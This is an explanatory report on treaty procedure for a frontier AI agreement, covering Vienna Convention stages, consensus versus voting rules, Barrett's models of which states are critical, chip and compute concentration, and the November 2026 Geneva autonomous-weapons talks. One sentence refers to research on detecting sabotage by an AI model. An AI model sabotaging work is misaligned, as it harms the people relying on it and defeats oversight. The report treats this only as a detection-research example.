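# Designing decision rules and mandates for negotiations on a frontier AI agreement

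## What a negotiating procedure decides, and where AI talks stand

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. To make one, someone opens the talks, delegates negotiate and settle a text, and each government decides whether to accept it. The treaty later becomes binding on the governments that did. A frontier AI agreement is an agreement between states on the development, testing or use of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It might, for example, cap the size of training runs or require governments to test models before companies release them. States could also put such measures in a legally non-binding declaration, which skips most of the stages of making a treaty.

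The procedure for the talks sets who is invited, what the talks may produce, how delegates make decisions and what must happen before the result takes effect. These rules determine what a government can achieve by refusing. Depending on the rules, a state that refuses the agreement, called a holdout, can either block it for everyone or only stay out while the others go ahead. A government with a veto at one stage of the talks can lose it at the next, even if its objection hasn't changed, because the stages can have different rules.

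A voting rule can let negotiators proceed without a state, but it cannot make an agreement effective without a critical state, meaning one whose absence defeats the agreement's purpose. For example, an agreement on the largest training runs could be valid law and still do very little if it left out a country whose companies carry out those runs.

Most of the law on these stages is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States signed that convention and never ratified it, which sounds like a large hole in any discussion of AI. It is a smaller one than it looks. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the rules grew out of long practice among states and count as customary law, which the Convention wrote down, and custom also binds states that never joined. (Lawyers can still argue about whether a particular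 article reflects custom.)

### Opening the talks and choosing a decision rule

The Convention's own history shows the stages of making a treaty and how long they can take. The UN General Assembly convened the conference through resolutions of December 1966 and December 1967. Delegates met in Vienna for two months in the spring of 1968 and for six weeks in 1969, and adopted the text on 22 May 1969, within two and a half years of the first resolution. The Convention opened for signature the next day and entered into force on 27 January 1980, more than ten years later.

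Those General Assembly resolutions were the negotiating mandate, the decision that opens talks and fixes their subject, intended legal form, participants, deadline and often their decision rule. What one refusing state can do about a mandate depends on the body that issues it. If the body works by consensus, the state can block the mandate or bargain it down until it permits little more than discussion. This happened in November 2026 at the UN weapons talks in Geneva, where any single country can block a proposal, according to *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026). In the General Assembly, the state can be outvoted. If a handful of governments start talks on their own, they don't need its consent. A government that wants no agreement at all will probably find it easiest to refuse at the mandate stage, because there is no text yet and it need not explain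 which obligation it cannot accept.

The rules of procedure come next. They set who chairs, who may speak and, most importantly, the decision rule, which is how much agreement the talks need to decide something. Four decision rules matter here.

Under consensus, the chair asks whether any participating state objects and, if none formally does, declares the decision adopted without a vote. Unanimity is stricter because every state has to say yes. People often confuse the two, and one determined state can block a decision under either. But under consensus, a government that mildly dislikes a text can stay silent and let it through, whereas unanimity requires it to support the text openly.

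A simple majority needs more votes for than against. Conferences commonly use it for points of procedure and rarely for the text of a treaty. The text usually needs a two-thirds majority, normally of the states "present and voting", which in UN practice excludes abstentions. Under that rule, the text passes if at least twice as many states vote for it as against it.

Take a conference of 150 states at which 30 have no wish to take sides:

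| Decision rule | What carries the text | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 150 states say yes | 1 state, and in the strict form an abstention is enough |
| Consensus | No state objects; the 30 stay silent | 1 state that formally objects |
| Two-thirds, present and voting | 80 of the 120 votes | 41 votes against |
| Simple majority, present and voting | 61 of the 120 votes | 60 votes against |

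Most arguments about procedure are about the gap between one state and 41. The gap shrinks quickly as the group gets smaller. Among three voting states, two can outvote the third under a two-thirds rule. Between two states, every rule in the table gives each side a veto, so the choice of rule would not matter in talks between Washington and Beijing alone.

Talks can also combine consensus with a voting fallback, which lets delegates decide by vote, usually with a two-thirds majority, once efforts to reach consensus have failed. Delegates still look for a text everyone can accept, but an isolated opponent knows it can be outvoted.

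Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a treaty text by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority decides on a different rule. A state that wants a veto at such a conference therefore has to obtain it early, either in the mandate or in the rules of procedure, and needs other states to agree. Once a forum runs on consensus, states can use up time by disputing procedure. The News International reported that Russian objections of this sort forced the cancellation of several formal meetings during a one-week conference in Geneva.

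During the negotiation itself, delegates trade drafts and the chair tries to merge them. Under consensus, one refusing state has leverage over every paragraph, because the whole text can be adopted at the end only if no participating state objects. A delegation that walks out gives up this veto, at least formally. Under a voting rule, a state's leverage depends on how many others would vote with it. However, the others may weaken the text for a critical state even when they could easily outvote it, because they need it to join afterwards.

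### Why adopting a text binds nobody

Adoption is the act by which negotiators settle the final text. Under Article 9, all the states that took part in drawing up the text must consent, except at an international conference, where adoption takes a two-thirds vote. The definitions in Article 2 of the Convention do not cover "international conference", so eight or twelve governments that draft a treaty together would do well to write down which rule they will use. When a treaty is drawn up within an international organisation, a representative organ usually adopts it by resolution, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection, and Article 5 of the Convention leaves the organisation's own rules in place.

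So a single state can block adoption under consensus, unanimity or the general rule of Article 9, but not under a two-thirds vote. The effect on an outvoted state is limited, however, because adoption does not oblige any state to carry out the treaty. A state takes on the treaty's obligations only if it later consents to be bound.

Under Articles 11 to 17 of the Vienna Convention, each state consents to a treaty individually, and no majority can consent on another state's behalf. Article 11 allows a state to consent by signature, an exchange of instruments, ratification, acceptance, approval, accession or any other means the states agree on. Articles 12 to 15 set out the conditions under which each of these counts. Under Article 16, consent normally takes effect when the state exchanges its instrument with the others, notifies them of it or deposits it with the depositary, the treaty's official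 custodian. Under Article 17, a state can consent to part of a treaty only if the treaty permits this or the other contracting states agree.

Keeping adoption separate from the decision to join has a practical purpose. If adoption bound everyone, two-thirds of a conference could impose obligations on the remaining third, and governments would hardly agree to vote on treaties at all. Because an outvoted state can still decline to join, it can accept losing a vote. The drawback is that a government can also help to adopt a text, take credit for it and never ratify it.

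Article 34 provides that a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state, meaning a state that is not a party, without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the third state to accept duties expressly and in writing, while Article 36 presumes its assent to rights until it indicates otherwise. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still come to bind third states if it becomes customary law. That normally takes widespread practice by states, and it would be unwise to plan a frontier AI agreement around it.

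Parties can still pressure an outsider by making it expensive to stay out, even if they impose no legal duty on it. In a video message to a UN summit in November 2026, President Macron suggested something similar for AI, arguing that access to markets should depend on agreement to the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported.

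### From signature to accession

After adoption, a treaty opens for signature, usually for a set period and at a set place. If the treaty also requires ratification, signing does not bind a state to it. The nuclear agency IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes this kind of signature as a willingness to continue the treaty-making process. But under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party. A government that signed a cap on training runs and then funded one far above the cap would arguably breach this obligation, even before the treaty bound anyone. A holdout can avoid the obligation by not signing, but it cannot stop other states from signing.

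Under Article 12, negotiators can also make signature itself binding. This is faster, but it only helps governments that can commit without first getting parliamentary approval.

States usually consent to a treaty by ratifying it. Many governments need their legislature's approval first, so a state may refuse to ratify a treaty that its president signed with enthusiasm. A state can also ratify with a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision for itself, unless the treaty prohibits the reservation or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 20, a reservation needs the acceptance of all parties if the treaty was negotiated by a limited number of states and each consented on the condition that all accept the whole text. A small AI treaty might well fall under this rule, which would let each party veto the others' reservations.

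A state that fails to ratify a treaty stays outside it. Whether that state also blocks the treaty for others depends on the conditions for entry into force, the moment when the treaty starts to bind the states that have consented. Article 24 of the Convention lets the negotiators set these conditions. If they set none, the treaty enters into force only once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. This default is easy to overlook and could undo what a voting rule had achieved, because any state that took part in drawing up and adopting the text counts as a negotiating state and could hold up the treaty indefinitely by doing nothing. Drafters can prevent this with one clause that sets the number of ratifications required. They can also deliberately give particular states a veto by requiring them to ratify first. Even a text with ordinary conditions may wait a long time. A related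 convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, had still not entered into force when the United Nations Treaty Collection compiled its guide.

Accession is how a state joins a treaty that it did not sign while it was open for signature. It has the same legal effect as ratification and usually happens after the treaty enters into force. A holdout cannot block another state's accession, though an existing party sometimes can. Under Article 15, a state can accede if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states had agreed to it. Otherwise all the parties must agree, so any one of them can keep a latecomer out. A small group that hopes to grow should therefore provide for accession in the text from the start.

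Even a treaty open to all states can exclude Taiwan if the UN Secretary-General is its depositary. The United Nations handbook on final clauses, the closing articles that govern signature and joining, describes two common wordings. One opens the treaty to "all States", as the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines does. The other, the "Vienna formula", lists who qualifies: members of the UN or its specialised agencies, parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, and in certain cases other states that the General Assembly invites. As depositary, the Secretary-General follows the Assembly on who counts as a state, and because of its 1971 decision on China's seat, he does not accept Taiwan's instruments for joining a treaty. The largest maker of advanced AI chips is Taiwanese, so if a frontier AI treaty deposited at the UN covers chip production, negotiators will need some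 other way to involve Taiwan.

### Four procedures

A designer can put these pieces together in many ways, but four procedures cover most of what people propose.

The talks can take place in a consensus forum, which makes decisions only when no member objects. All the major powers may be willing to take part because each of them can block the mandate, the text or both.

A UN process with a voting fallback usually starts from a General Assembly mandate and is open to all members. Delegates try for consensus and vote if they can't reach it. A lone opponent can delay adoption but not prevent it, and can then decide whether to join.

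In a small-group (or minilateral) start, a few states begin negotiating and invite others later. Uninvited states cannot block an agreement, but participants usually can, because the general rule of Article 9 requires the consent of every state that helped draw up the text.

Lastly, some states can adopt a treaty and leave it open for others to join later. Holdouts can stay outside for as long as they like, but if they do join, they accept terms they did not write.

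This last procedure applies after a text is adopted, so it can follow any of the other three. Two governments could agree on a text and add an accession clause, and a UN conference would almost certainly include one. The other three can also be combined, for instance when a small group drafts a text and takes it to the General Assembly for a vote.

### AI talks in late November 2026

As of 24 November 2026, no negotiation on a binding global treaty on frontier AI appears to be under way. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The summit did not aim at a treaty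 or binding rules, as Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reported. The Geneva weapons talks, which deal with autonomous weapons rather than frontier models in general, ended on 21 November with a two-year extension and no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

The United States and China have a separate bilateral dialogue and a planned channel for AI incidents, both described in The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). Neither country signed the September call for common rules and a possible UN institution, though 22 other leaders had endorsed the call at its launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

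One report does not fit this picture neatly. In July, China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported the signing of an agreement on a global AI organisation, probably WAICO, a Chinese-backed body that India has stayed out of, as The Tribune notes. An agreement that founds an organisation can be a treaty, but it is different from one that sets limits or safety duties for the most capable models.

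On 19 November President Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls super intelligence, and that his government would not allow it, as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. A government that keeps this position can block a mandate in Geneva by objecting, but in the General Assembly it has one vote and no veto.

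## Working out which states the agreement cannot do without

A designer should work out which states are critical before choosing a forum or a decision rule, because the answer determines how much the rule can achieve. If a likely opponent is critical, the others gain little by outvoting it. If the agreement can work without any of its likely opponents, a voting rule is very useful, and a consensus forum needlessly gives those opponents a veto.

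Designers first need to decide what the agreement is for, because the states that matter for reporting accidents are not the same as the ones that matter for capping training runs. A state is critical if the agreement would fail to achieve its aim without it, even if all the others joined and complied. Designers should apply this test to groups of states too, since an agreement may still work if any one of three countries stays out but fail if all three do.

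### How the aim changes the list

The economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods helps identify which states the agreement needs. These goods benefit every country, including those that contributed nothing to them. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett sorts them by how the total supply depends on what each country does. The category names below come from *Why cooperate?*, his book on the same subject.

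With an aggregate-effort good, countries' contributions add up, so avoiding a tonne of greenhouse gas emissions counts the same in any country. With a weakest-link good, the country that does least sets the level for everyone, so smallpox remained a threat until the last country had eliminated it. A single-best-effort good is one that one country can supply for all, such as the polio vaccines that American researchers developed and the whole world now uses.

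A shared standard for testing AI models is mostly an aggregate effort. Each government that adopts it adds some safety, even if a large country stays out. Standards also become more useful as more countries adopt them, which can make enforcement unnecessary. Barrett's example is Sweden, which switched to driving on the right in 1967 to match its neighbours. So a testing standard can start with whichever states are willing, and perhaps no single state is critical. This holds only while the tests place little burden on developers. If a test delays a product by six months, developers elsewhere gain by skipping it, and their governments have a reason to stay out.

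A limit on training is much closer to a weakest-link good. If twelve countries could exceed the limit and eleven comply, the twelfth can still build the system the limit was meant to prevent. Every state that could exceed the limit is therefore critical. Barrett warns that a treaty may be the wrong tool for such goods, because joining a treaty is voluntary and a weakest-link good requires everyone to take part.

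Smallpox eradication shows that a weakest-link effort can succeed. Barrett cites estimates that about $100 million in international aid helped produce benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. The last country with the disease also had a strong reason to eliminate it, because it could then stop vaccinating its own people. The last country outside a training limit may have the opposite incentive, because it alone could keep developing frontier systems. It would want to join only if it feared the system it could build more than it valued the lead. Governments disagree about whether the danger outweighs the lead, and no procedure will settle that for them.

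Incident notification needs the state where the incident started, the state whose company built the system, and the states that have to defend themselves. Barrett notes that Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret, and other countries lost the chance to prepare. China had no legal duty to report the disease, because the health regulations of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Nobody knows in advance where the next AI incident will start. But two states can still gain from warning each other about incidents that affect them both, even if a third does not join.

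Some safety research is a "single best effort" good, which needs to be provided only once. If one country finds a reliable way to detect sabotage by an AI model and publishes it, everyone can use it. Barrett expects a country to pay for such a good alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. If no country benefits that much, several have to share the cost, as European governments did for the physics laboratory CERN. A country that refuses to contribute can't stop the others from funding the work.

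A real agreement will often combine several of these aims. A designer should then test each main obligation separately, because a country may be critical to the cap on training but optional for everything else in the treaty.

### Who has the developers, the computers and the chips

A few countries do most of the world's AI development, and the United States and China lead the rest by a wide margin, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Most public estimates in this area trace back to data from Epoch, a research institute. For example, Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch's database of notable models showed the two countries accounting for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models as of August 2026.

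Hardware is spread a little more widely. Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2025, the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%. (GPUs are the processors that do most AI work.) *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for October 2025 in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip: 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries together. It cites the same Epoch page for its percentages, so it isn't independent confirmation of Epoch's estimate.

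These counts come from a small sample, which totals about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Three months later, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at more than ten times that, an estimate Epoch built from financial reports and analysts' figures. According to the website *US vs China*, Epoch's cluster data covers roughly 10–20% of global performance. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11%, but it measures gigawatts of power and draws on Epoch's separate data about chip owners, so the difference between 15% and 11% is not evidence of a Chinese decline.

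It also matters whether a figure describes where the chips are or who owns them. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies can put their chips in data centres abroad, where the host government also has a say over them. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that the top frontier laboratories do not use much of the world's AI compute. A limit that bound only those laboratories would leave a lot of hardware for others to train on.

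TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Chips sold by the American company Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and chips sold by China's Huawei provide a small but growing share.

Further up the supply chain, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) names five places whose companies control the chokepoints: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean firms make much of the fast memory that AI processors need, and Japanese firms supply silicon wafers and chemicals. Belfield counts companies rather than market shares, and finds that many steps in the chain have only one to three, while each sensitive item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's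 list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. His figures are two years old, though chip factories and their suppliers take a long time to replace.

### How many members make joining worthwhile

Besides knowing which states have the capacity, a designer needs to know how many must join before membership is worthwhile. Barrett's small model for finding this number goes back to *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Members keep a self-enforcing agreement because it suits them, since no outside authority can make them. The version here follows Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a later Barrett paper.

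Suppose ten identical states each choose whether to contribute to a public good. A state that contributes gives up *c*, and its contribution gives all ten states, itself included, a benefit *b* each. No state contributes on its own because *b* is smaller than *c*. But ten times *b* is larger than *c*, so all of them would be better off if all contributed.

Each state first decides whether to join the agreement. The members then decide together whether to contribute, and after that each outsider decides for itself. It is easiest to work backwards. Outsiders do nothing, since they would pay *c* to get *b*. If there are *m* members and all of them contribute, each ends up with *mb* − *c*, so contributing pays only if *m* is at least *c*/*b*. Call the smallest whole number that meets this condition *k*. (The slides require a number strictly greater than *c*/*b*. This changes the answer only when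 *c*/*b* is itself a whole number and *k* members exactly break even.)

With *c* = 3.5 and *b* = 1, *k* is 4:

| States that contribute | Each contributor's result | Each outsider's result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | no outsiders |

With four members, nobody wants to leave. If one did, the other three would be contributing at a loss and would stop, so the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. With five members, each wants to leave, because the other four would keep contributing and the leaver's payoff would rise from 1.5 to 4. It would save its cost of 3.5 and lose only the benefit of 1 it got from its own contribution. The agreement therefore settles at four members.

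Four members produce a total gain of only 26 across the ten states, while full participation would produce 65. Each outsider gains eight times as much as each member, so every state would prefer to be one of the six that stay out. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds a stable group of three with a cost of 5 and a benefit of 2, however many other states there are, and notes that agreements of this kind typically improve very little on having no agreement.

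The states here are identical, so the agreement needs four members but no particular state. The designer can write that number into the treaty as a participation threshold.

### What makes one state critical

Now suppose there are only four states and one is larger than the others. Its contribution gives every state 3 instead of 1, at the same cost of 3.5. It still won't act alone. But if it and any one of the others contribute, every state gets 4 and both contributors come out 0.5 ahead. If the three smaller states contribute without it, every state gets 3 and each of them loses 0.5. The large state is critical because no group can come out ahead without it, while each of the smaller states is replaceable.

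But size alone doesn't make a state critical. A state is critical when the others can't make up for its absence. If the same large state were in a group with nine ordinary ones, any four of the nine could make the agreement worthwhile without it.

An outsider can also undo what the members do. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett points out that when some countries cut pollution, dirty production tends to move to the countries that don't, which he calls trade leakage. AI researchers, chips and customers could similarly move to a country without a training limit. In the example of ten equal states, if half of every contribution leaks away, the benefit *b* falls from 1 to 0.5. The agreement then needs seven members to break even, whereas four were enough to gain from it before. If a single outsider could take in all the displaced work, no group without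 it would gain anything.

### Where the model fits AI badly

Barrett had problems like pollution in mind. Real states differ in their costs as well as their effects, and the state whose restraint would help most may also have the most to lose. In the example with four states, if the large state's cost rises from 3.5 to 7, it refuses to contribute because it would get only 6 even if all four contributed.

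The basic model leaves out side payments, in which some states compensate others, but they would help here. When all four states contribute, each of the three smaller states gains 2.5 and the large state loses 1. If each smaller state pays the large state 0.5, the large state gains 0.5 and the smaller states still gain 2 each. The 1990 amendments to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used payments in this way, compensating developing countries for the extra costs of complying.

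However, someone has to make sure the paying states keep paying. In the example, each smaller state would collect 5 instead of 2 if it dropped out while the other two kept the deal alive. For this reason, Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) argues that compensation alone can do almost nothing to widen cooperation. It is also hard to imagine anyone paying Washington or Beijing enough cash to make up for a training limit. Access to chips or security assurances would be more plausible forms of compensation.

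The model also takes for granted that members can see whether the others contribute, which is a large assumption for AI. A member that secretly runs a forbidden training job keeps the benefits of membership without contributing, and the others don't know that they should stop contributing too. Belfield suggests usage reports from large data centres, along with cryptographic checks on randomly chosen chips that would show whether a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing. Inspections could come later, but they could take many years to agree. The International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years from its founding to agree its model inspection agreement. Until such checks work, a state that hosts large data centres and refuses inspection could be critical to the agreement even if it has no frontier developer of its own.

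Penalties for outsiders can also change which states the agreement needs. Barrett and Dannenberg modelled a group that contributes to a public good and puts tariffs on every state that doesn't. If the outsiders can't retaliate, the tariffs may be enough to bring them all in. If they can, the best case is a tipping point, a level of membership above which every outsider does better by joining and below which nobody wants to go first. In their laboratory experiment, players tried such tariffs less often when a majority had to agree than when any one player could impose them, but the attempts were more likely to succeed. President Macron wants to tie market access to AI security principles, and in 2018 he called for no new trade agreements with powers that did not respect the Paris climate agreement. The United States and China can both retaliate, so any plan to use such penalties for an AI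 agreement should allow for retaliation.

Finally, the model assumes that *b* is positive for every state. If a government thinks a training limit is bad for it, its *b* is negative, and it won't join however many others do unless someone changes its mind or its incentives.

### Do only the United States and China matter?

For a training limit, both countries are clearly critical. If the agreement left out either one, a state with a large share of the world's AI computers and several capable developers could carry on as before. This does not show that no other country matters.

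The states that supply advanced chips are the most obvious ones the agreement cannot do without. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that a new international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety rules. Only the five supplier states would need to take part actively. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that these chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips, so ordinary trade would mostly continue. Stockpiling would not help a country evade the rule for long, because new generations of chips overtake old ones within a few years at most.

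A supplier's power depends on how many rivals it has. If only one company in the world can carry out a step in chipmaking, its government can cut off the supply of new chips by itself. If companies in three countries can do it, all three governments have to refuse, since any one of them can defeat the embargo by continuing to supply. A designer who wants to use this leverage should apply the test for critical states to the suppliers too.

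China isn't among the five, so in principle the suppliers could restrain it without its consent. In practice, this would probably slow China rather than stop it. China already has a substantial stock of AI computers and makes its own chips, and it can keep training on both. Belfield judged in 2024 that a fully Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away, but Huawei's share has grown since. Chip controls can make staying outside more expensive for China, but an agreement on training limits would still need to include China.

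The other suppliers are unlikely to use export controls against the United States. Belfield attributes their cooperation with existing American controls partly to alliance politics and partly to shared worry about China. He also expects importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent a system that allows only some states to have the chips, a complaint also made about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Still, if the United States and China made a deal without Taiwan or the Netherlands, they would leave out governments that could help enforce it against everyone else.

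Open-weight models weaken the two-state view in a different way. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. This matters little for a cap on the largest training runs, because downloading a model doesn't give a country the computers to train the next one. It matters a great deal for rules about how people use dangerous models. The original developer can't recall the parameters once they are public, so every country that hosts suitable servers has a part in enforcement. Before publication, the critical states are all those whose developers could release such a model, because a single release would create this enforcement problem.

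It is uncertain how far open models trail the best closed ones. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at about three months for some capabilities in one passage and at more than six months in another. They also expect security agencies to press developers not to publish models once they become dangerous enough, which would widen the gap.

Another group to consider is the fast followers, countries that could reach the frontier some time after the leaders. No mid-sized economy looks able to do this alone at present. Abecassis and colleagues concede this but argue that a group could. They cite projections that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computers for it $20.6 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues advocate such a partnership, so their optimism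 should be discounted somewhat. But if they are roughly right, a dozen countries could be essential to the agreement as a group, even though it could do without any one of them.

A training limit would also make it easier for other countries to catch up, because the leaders would have to stop at the cap. A country two years behind may now stay two years behind, but under a fixed cap it would reach the cap two years after the leaders, with cheaper hardware and better methods than they had. Belfield assumes that frontier training will continue to need huge, visible concentrations of chips, and he accepts that his approach would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms or training across many sites changed that. The list for a training limit should therefore include every state that could plausibly reach the cap during the life of the agreement, even if it has no frontier developer when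 the talks begin.

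## Choosing a consensus forum, and planning a way out of it

The main reason to choose a consensus forum for a frontier AI agreement is that critical states will more readily enter talks they can stop. Any other member can also block the talks, so supporters should know before the first meeting where they would take the subject if that happens.

### How one state can block: Geneva, November 2026

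The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) shows what a state that refuses to agree can do under consensus. The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, and the main subject was autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human approval. The conference concerned weapons rather than frontier models, and Anews points out that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

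Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the parties start negotiating binding rules, and around 100 countries supported such rules, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. Any single party could block the proposal under consensus, whereas under a two-thirds rule 86 votes would have carried it even if the other 42 parties had all voted against it.

On the opening day, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. An objection to the agenda holds up every item at once, and the objecting state does not have to defend a position on any of them. Russia's reasons may not have been mainly about autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported before the conference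 that Russia was fighting over procedure to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. Negotiations on a frontier AI agreement could stall in the same way, over a war or territorial dispute unrelated to AI.

Russia had already used the rules of procedure for this purpose. At the parties' 2024 annual meeting, it would confirm the rules only if the other parties restricted what observers could do, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024). The parties held that meeting informally, as they had the year before. In 2025 they kept the annual meeting to 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

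Meeting informally lets a chair keep working when a state blocks the formal session, but it can exclude everyone except the parties. After Russia's objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled in November 2026, much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained that observers could not follow many of the discussions. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of several non-party states, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on one in The Guardian.

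A state can gain a lot at the mandate stage by objecting to one word. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the parties settled on "develop" rather than "negotiate". The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

The text was already weaker by then. Between conferences, the parties negotiate in a group of governmental experts, which had spent three years on the "elements" of a possible instrument and adopted them by consensus on 4 September. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". A delegation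 with a veto can ask for such deletions without offering anything in return.

The final report gives a dissatisfied state another chance to block agreement. At the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia alone blocked the final document after four weeks of talks, because it objected to passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. In Geneva, the parties reached a decision on autonomous weapons shortly before five on Saturday morning. But disputes over procedure kept them from carrying out the conference's purpose, a formal review of the Convention and its existing protocols.

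### What the parties agreed, and who opposed binding rules

The group of experts now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028. It is to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on how international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it should recommend what legal form the instrument takes, including whether it becomes a binding protocol to the CCW. (The reports give the verb as "elaborate" or "develop", probably because both translate the same French word.)

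The new mandate goes a little further than the previous one, under which the group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group can now work on the instrument itself. However, any party can still block the text or the recommendation in 2028, and can later block the parties' decision on whether to make the instrument binding.

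Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Nakamitsu is right that the mandate leaves that path open, but the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 made no concession that would prevent them from opposing such rules again in 2028.

Press accounts differ on who those states were. Khaama Press names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, reports that diplomats said the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the talks, while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. RBC-Ukraine also lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as opponents of new binding law.

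The accounts of the United States' position are easy to reconcile, because it did not want binding rules but was more cooperative than Russia in how it pursued that aim. In October it voted against a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations and proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, but it accepted two years instead of five.

Germany is harder to place. Its foreign ministry told the outlet heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol that could win consensus, but would also support a different mandate, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. A diplomat could accurately describe that position as support or as opposition. China is also hard to place. In Geneva it expressed openness to a new protocol, but it had abstained on the October resolution. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute Ifri told Excélsior that China's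 ambiguity was deliberate, because it favours a binding instrument only once conditions are ripe.

Consensus makes such positions easy to hold. As long as Russia was certain to object, no other government had to decide whether to block a binding mandate itself. If Russia had given way, some of the quieter states might have had to object in its place, so a designer should not assume that the loudest objector is the only one.

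### The case for giving every state a veto

A consensus forum may still be worth using for AI, because it can bring in states that would reject a stricter treaty. The CCW's rules on landmines are an example. In May 1996 its parties adopted Amended Protocol II, which requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable and, outside marked and monitored areas, to destroy or deactivate themselves. Many governments thought this far too weak and wanted a complete ban, which they agreed in a separate treaty a year later. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel all stayed outside the ban but joined Amended Protocol II.

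So the consensus forum produced weak rules, but they bind the major military powers, which the other process's stronger rules do not. Which outcome is better depends on how much of the harm the states outside the stronger rules could cause. In a frontier AI agreement, a modest testing duty that the United States and China would apply might achieve more than a strict one without them.

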